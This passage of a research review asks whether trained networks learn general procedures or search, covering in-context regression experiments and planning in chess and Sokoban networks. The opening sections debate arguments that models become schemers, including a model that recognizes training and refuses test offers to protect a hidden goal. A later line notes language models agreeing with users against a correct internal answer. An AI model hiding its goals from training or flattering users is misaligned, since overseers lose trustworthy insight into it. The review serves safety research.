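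Training can also test for some unintended goals directly. Carlsmith considers a model that wants gold coins over all time when the intended goal is to collect them within each training episode. Developers can offer it fewer coins now in return for more later, and train it not to accept. This works only while the model doesn't understand that it is in training. Once it does, it could turn down the offer to protect its goal.

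### Counting possible goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, rejected both the simplicity argument and the related counting argument, which Carlsmith had found more persuasive. The counting argument is that many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so a trained model is likely to be a schemer unless something prevents it. Belrose and Pope replied that a parallel argument about memorization wrongly predicts that trained networks will fail on new data, because far more functions fit a training set and fail elsewhere than generalize. In one of their examples, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems, although nearly all of the functions that fit those problems get most other sums wrong.

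One objection to simplicity arguments is that they would wrongly predict memorization. It holds that a network that memorizes could return a constant outside the training set, which is simpler than returning the right answers, so a simplicity bias should favour memorizing. This comparison leaves out the description needed to store the training answers and recognize the inputs they belong to. For addition, that takes much longer to describe than the rule. The full description therefore favours generalizing, which matches what networks do, so the objection doesn't show that simplicity arguments fail in general.

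The reply to the counting version is similar. Belrose and Pope counted all functions equally, but simpler functions correspond to more parameter settings. One commenter described counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing, because a short description leaves more bits free to take any value, so it can be completed in more ways. Counting parameter settings implies that networks should generalize. The argument about goals still holds, but it now depends on how training weights different goals. Another commenter asked what counting still adds once those weightings determine the answer.

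Belrose and Pope also cited evidence about the weights, namely that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. A schemer, by contrast, must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues that it has left the test environment. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising on its own at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The tendency they cite is real, but networks can learn sensitive functions when the data require them, and any model that follows instructions has to respond to small differences in wording.

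They also doubted that an internal objective, if a model had one, would govern its behaviour. Suppose a hospital system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With more plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating, rather than start to blackmail the management. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves described the claim that search leads to coherent objectives as an assumption.

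A video-game experiment from the discussion partly fits both views. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, which is a simpler goal than the intended one. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct this, even though countless odd goals would still have fitted the data. One commenter replied that the agent was far too limited to scheme, and that a model that can scheme gives the right answers whatever its goal, so almost every goal fits all possible training data. The same commenter acknowledged that scheming takes more computation than honesty, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, so a preference for fast programs makes scheming less likely.

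*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It uses a puzzle about a random chord of a circle, a straight line between two points on its edge. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the midpoint at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until one says how the chord is chosen, and the same is true of a random goal. The post treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the counting method is from how developers actually train these systems.

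A critic objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any way of counting that doesn't build in human values. The author answered with an analogy from biology. Only a vanishingly small share of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution gave legs to nearly every animal that intelligent. We don't yet know how hard it is to design a training process that selects for harmless goals as reliably.

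## Experiments on when networks learn a general procedure instead of a lookup table

If training favours short descriptions, a network that trains on enough different tasks should stop storing answers and start computing them. One way to test this is through in-context learning, in which a trained network works out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a language model will usually translate the fourth without being told to. It may have recognized a task from its training data, or it may be using a method that also works on tasks it has never seen.

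### Two ways to solve a regression task

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which both solutions have exact formulas. Each task is a list $w$ of eight numbers drawn from a bell curve. An input $x$ is another list of eight random numbers, and the target is $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer receives up to 16 inputs from a single task and predicts each target from the pairs before it. In training, $w$ always comes from a fixed set $w_1, \dots, w_T$, but the inputs and noise are new every time.

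The memorizing solution stores all $T$ tasks. After $n$ examples, it estimates

$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - w_i \cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

Stored tasks that fit the examples well get most of the weight. No other predictor has a lower average loss on the training tasks.

The general solution is ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty:

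$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs so far. This formula contains no stored tasks, and it is the best predictor if every task is newly drawn from the bell curve.

Suppose that each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −2, and the network is tested on a new task, 0.5. Every example has $x = 1$ and, ignoring the noise, $y = 0.5$. Ridge regression estimates 0.4 after one example and 0.49 after 16. With more examples, the memorizing solution converges to 1, the nearer of its stored tasks, rather than 0.5.

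### A threshold in the number of training tasks

The main network had eight layers. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the memorizing solution, predicting well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues then trained the network on more sequences from the same tasks. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra training brought the network closer to the memorizing solution, as one would expect. With $2^{15}$ tasks or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression, on both old and new tasks, even though the memorizing solution would still have had a lower training loss. The loss therefore can't explain this result, and some inductive bias must have favoured the general solution.

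The transformer might have stored only rough versions of the training tasks, which would also help it on new tasks. To check this, the researchers blurred the tasks stored in the memorizing solution by the amount that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version.

The threshold rose to about $2^{15}$ tasks when each task was a list of 16 numbers and to $2^{16}$ when it was a list of 32. To do well on new tasks by memorizing, a network would have to store a task close to every possible one, and the number of stored tasks needed grows exponentially with the length of the list. Transformers trained on $2^{20}$ tasks stayed close to ridge regression at all three lengths, while the memorizing solution moved further from ridge regression as the lists got longer.

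In the maze example, the table and the search routine gave the same answers, so only their lengths mattered. Here the longer solution also fits the training data better, so to predict which solution a network will learn, we have to weigh length against loss.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did this for three settings, each with a memorizing and a general solution.

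| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorizing solution | General solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The type of the next ball from an unknown urn | Work out which training urn it is | Count the balls seen so far |
| Linear regression | The next target, as above | Work out which training task it is | Ridge regression |
| Classification | The label of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence | Recall the item's label from training | Find the item in the sequence and copy its label |

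In the urn setting, the general solution adds one to the count of each type of ball. If there are eight types and five of the first 20 balls are red, the predicted probability that the next ball is red is $6/28$, or 21 percent.

To place a network between the two solutions, they measured the distance $d$ between predictions. If $h$ is the network, $G$ the general solution and $M$ the memorizing one, the relative distance is

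$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)} + 1\right).$$

A network's relative distance is 0 if it predicts exactly as the general solution $G$ does and 1 if it matches the memorizing solution $M$. For example, if $G$ and $M$ are 0.5 apart, a network at distance 0.1 from $G$ and 0.4 from $M$ has a relative distance of 0.2.

In all three settings, networks memorized when trained on few tasks and generalized when trained on many. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks behaved first like the general solution and later like the memorizing one, a pattern that earlier work had called transient generalization.

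Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns by treating training as Bayesian inference over the two solutions. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

In the first term, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing solution's average loss is on the training tasks. An ideal Bayesian learner would multiply this by $N$, but networks improve more slowly as they train, so the formula uses the smaller power $N^{1-\alpha}$. The second term comes from a prior that halves a solution's probability for each additional unit of $K^\beta$, where $K$ estimates the solution's Kolmogorov complexity by the compressed size of its code and stored data. The predicted output averages the two solutions' outputs, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorizing one.

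The formula's only free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The researchers fitted them to some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, and the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including at checkpoints they hadn't used for the fit. Across 72 combinations of setting, width, context length and task size, the formula's weight on memorizing had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the measured relative distance in each setting.

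### Why the general solution can come first

Early in training, the complexity term dominates, so the shorter solution wins. As in the two-part code, more data can then justify the longer one. The two terms balance at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$, the complexity term is 100 and $\gamma\,\Delta L = 0.5$, the change comes at $(100/0.5)^2 = 40{,}000$ steps. It is abrupt, with the weight on memorizing rising from 22 percent at 39,000 steps to 78 percent at 41,000. Doubling the number of tasks might raise the complexity term to 200 and lower $\gamma\,\Delta L$ to 0.4, since a longer list of stored tasks covers more of the possibilities and has less of an advantage. That would delay the change to 250,000 steps, more than six times as long.

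Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in the urn setting, where the time before the networks changed grew faster than the number of tasks. The last two networks changed later than predicted, which the researchers link to the falling learning rate. The formula also doesn't cover the very start of training, when the networks behave like neither solution.

On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found may partly reflect how long they trained their networks. They had concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression, and they found the same threshold when they trained a smaller network for two million steps. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that conclusion because, in their experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly toward memorizing. But they note that if there are so many tasks that the two solutions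 give nearly the same predictions, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the network may never switch to memorizing.

The formula assumes that networks have a built-in preference for short programs, so its good fit doesn't establish that they do. Its complexity term grows with the number of tasks, but so does the time needed to store them. A race between memorizing and generalizing, like the one Song and Ye describe for modular division, could therefore produce similar curves. Removing either assumption from the formula made its predictions worse, but this doesn't show whether the penalty comes from program length or learning speed.

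### Penalties and network size

Raventós and colleagues also varied the strength of weight decay, which acts as a pressure toward simplicity. As they raised it across three orders of magnitude, the networks switched to the general solution at steadily lower numbers of tasks, as one would expect if the penalty favours the solution that stores less. The penalty also made the networks' predictions worse overall.

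Increasing the network's size had the opposite effect, up to a point. A smaller network with four layers switched from memorizing to the general procedure between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised this threshold. Widening the main network made no difference. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, widening the layers that process each position separately also led to more memorization.

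Their formula represents this with the exponent $\beta$, which fell exponentially with width. For example, if the memorizing solution takes 10,000 bits and the general one 1,000, the difference between $K_M^\beta$ and $K_G^\beta$ is 9,000 at $\beta = 1$ but only 68 at $\beta = 0.5$. But $\beta$ is fitted to the networks' behaviour, so the formula describes the effect of width without explaining it.

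These results support the 2019 claim that limited capacity favours general procedures, but a hard limit on storage does not explain them. A network that generalizes first and memorizes later already had enough capacity to store the tasks when it was generalizing. The main network of Raventós and colleagues has about 1.6 million weights in its layers, which can store about 5.7 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing $2^{15}$ tasks at ten bits per number takes only 2.6 million bits.

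Computation may be the tighter limit. The memorizing solution has to compare every stored task with the examples, and the network has only about 4,000 hidden units at each position in the sequence. That is too few to give each of $2^{15}$ tasks its own unit, although the network could spread the comparisons over several positions or approximate them. Neither group tested which limit matters.

### A case with an exact solution

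Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, simplified the network until they could calculate its whole course of training. It has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, and it predicts the target for one new input $x_q$ from $N$ examples without noise. After leaving out a set of weights that should be zero in the ideal solution, the prediction is

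$$\hat y = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i\Big)^{\!\top} W x_q ,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of trainable weights. With inputs of $D$ numbers, scaled to have a variance of $1/D$, and many examples, the prediction is exact for every task if $W$ is $D$ times the identity matrix. Because $\hat y$ is linear in $W$, gradient descent on the squared error has an exact solution in which each independent direction of the weights approaches its final value at its own exponential rate.

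With ten numbers per input and ten training tasks, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, both errors fell. The learned $W$ also came closer to a multiple of the identity as the number of tasks grew, so in this model the general solution is visible in the weights.

Here $W$ has $D^2$ entries, and each training prompt constrains one combination of them. With fewer than $D^2$ prompts and no weight decay, some changes to $W$ don't affect the training predictions, so the network can fit the data exactly without having the right $W$. The gap between training and test error peaks at $D^2$ prompts, similar to the peak at the interpolation threshold in double descent.

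This experiment tests task diversity less directly than the earlier ones, because every prompt has its own task, so adding tasks also adds data. Raventós and colleagues could vary the two separately. The experiment also doesn't test capacity, because the network grows only when the inputs get longer, which makes the task harder too.

### Regression as gradient descent

Whether ridge regression in a network counts as learned optimization depends on how the network computes it. Suppose we start from the guess $v = 0$ and take one step of gradient descent on the average squared error over the examples,

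$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - v \cdot x_i)^2 .$$

The gradient at $v = 0$ is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so a gradient descent step of size $D$ gives $v = \frac{D}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction $v \cdot x_q$ equals the prediction of Bai and Huang's network when $W$ is $D$ times the identity. Their network therefore learns to take one gradient step on the examples in its input.

In 2022 and 2023, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues constructed weights with which transformers would perform gradient descent in this way. These constructions show that a transformer can do it, but Raventós and colleagues noted that whether trained transformers match them still needed testing. In the solvable model, the trained transformer does match. But the evidence is a comparison of weights rather than an intervention, and the architecture can hardly do anything else, since it can learn only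 the matrix $W$.

One gradient step is also a fixed formula that doesn't compare candidates. A network that took many steps, improving an estimate of $w$ from layer to layer, would come closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, with the squared error on the examples as its objective.

By that definition, the memorizing solution is at least as good a candidate for search as the general one. It scores each stored task by how well it fits the examples and gives the best ones the most weight. Adding training tasks therefore moved the networks away from a method that compares options explicitly. The threshold experiments support the claim that diverse tasks favour general procedures, but they don't show that those procedures search. Raventós, Wurgaft and their colleagues compared outputs, so they couldn't tell whether a network reaches ridge-like predictions by gradient steps or in some other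 way.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have looked more directly for search inside networks that play board games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a separate search program that tries out moves. The researchers removed that program and used only the network, a 15-layer transformer that proposes a move after a single pass. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a word in a text, so they could examine what it computes about each square.

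They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. The best line of play in each lasts at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply. Their main intervention was to run the network on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece added, and copy its internal activity on one square into a run on the original position. If the network relied on information about that square, its preference for the right move should weaken.

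In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the most influential square not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. When they blocked the heads that follow the third piece's possible moves from reading its landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles with longer lines.

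So the network uses information about a future move when it chooses the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the same network considers more than one line and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

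Look-ahead inside the network doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the move from a middle layer was right but the final move was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' interventions on 8,648 of these puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

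The late layers tended to replace the right move, often a sacrifice, with a safer one. To test whether a bias toward safety caused this, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity in a direction that reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. The network then found the right move in 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent: the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

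On these puzzles, the search that generates the network's training targets put an average of 93.1 percent of the weight on the right move, so the training objective wasn't at fault. The researchers suggest that such positions were rare in training, where playing safe is usually sensible. This gives some support to Belrose and Pope's doubt that an internal objective would govern a model's behaviour, because here a learned preference overrode a calculation that had produced the right answer.

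### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no search program and no built-in model of how boxes move. The network runs its layers three times before each move.

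The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the network's memory of each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute.

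They intervened by writing a plan into the network's memory. They built levels with a short route, which the network took by default, and a long one. They then added the probe's "never" signal to squares on the short route and the signal for the correct direction to the start of the long one. The table shows how often, in percent, the network solved the level by the long route with these signals and with random signals of the same strength.

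| What the intervention redirected | Layer 1: probe | Random | Layer 2: probe | Random | Layer 3: probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's path | 94.6 | 33.7 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| The path of a box | 56.2 | 31.5 | 72.7 | 30.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random signals gave erratic results, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the comparison looks close only for boxes in the first layer. The plans therefore help cause the moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which the network plans a route through an obstacle or to a poor target and then changes it.

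*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar network could do this, based on its weights. Some of the weights encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. At an obstacle, the network stores a negative value. The same weights carry that value back along the plan and erase its last few steps, which lets another route take over. This is a form of backtracking, as in hand-written search programs.

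Of these networks, the Sokoban players come closest to being mesa-optimizers, since they build candidate plans, discard bad ones and act on the result. But the 2019 definition also requires an objective represented inside the system, and Bush and colleagues changed only the plan. A stronger test would be to find where the network represents the goal of getting boxes onto targets, change it, and see whether the same planning process then produces plans for a different goal.

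These results fit the earlier argument that recurrent networks are better suited to search, but recurrence isn't required. The chess network has no loop, and Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a feed-forward network that plays Sokoban.

### Many narrow rules instead of one algorithm

Language models don't always use an algorithm, even for tasks that have a short one. According to Sandmann and colleagues' summary, Nikankin and colleagues looked inside language models doing arithmetic and found that an ensemble of heuristics can produce the answers without any general algorithm. For 47 + 36, one heuristic might favour answers between 80 and 90 and another answers that end in 3, which together pick out 83 without either one adding the numbers.

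The small transformers that grokked modular addition did learn a general method, after long training on that one problem, usually with weight decay. Arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns, so a collection of rough rules may lower its loss enough that an exact method would lower it little further. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model with different amounts of arithmetic or different penalties and then examining the mechanism it learns.

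The chess network combines both kinds of computation. After its early layers, it favors simple captures, and later it favors moves that give check. Most of its playing strength appears only in the last few layers, where it also sometimes drops a correctly calculated move for a safer one. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in language models, where the middle layers contain a correct answer but the final output repeats a false example from the prompt or agrees with the user. A network that contains an algorithm may therefore still use simpler rules for many of its decisions.

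### Which experiments varied the pressure toward simplicity

The experiments that changed the pressure toward simplicity didn't look for search, and those that found something like search didn't change the pressure.

| Work | What varied in training | How the researchers identified the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Number of tasks, amount of data, weight decay, width, depth | Outputs on old and new tasks |
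| Wurgaft and colleagues | Number of tasks, training time, width | Outputs compared with two formulas |
| Bai and Huang | Number of tasks, together with the amount of data | Errors, and weights compared with a known solution |
| Jenner and colleagues | Nothing | Copied activity, blocked connections |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Nothing | The same interventions, and shifted preferences |
| Bush and colleagues | Training time | Plans written into memory |

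The game-playing networks show that ordinary training can produce look-ahead and planning, which partly addresses the worry that small improvements might never lead to them. They don't show that compression was the reason, because a network that plans solves more Sokoban levels, so training would favour planning even without a preference for short descriptions.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training Sokoban networks with different widths, amounts of weight decay and numbers of training levels, then writing plans into each network. If compression matters, these interventions should work better in networks under more pressure to compress, even when the networks solve the same share of levels. Bush and colleagues have already used their probes to follow one network through training. They found that readable plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit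 from extra thinking time, so the method can detect when planning develops.
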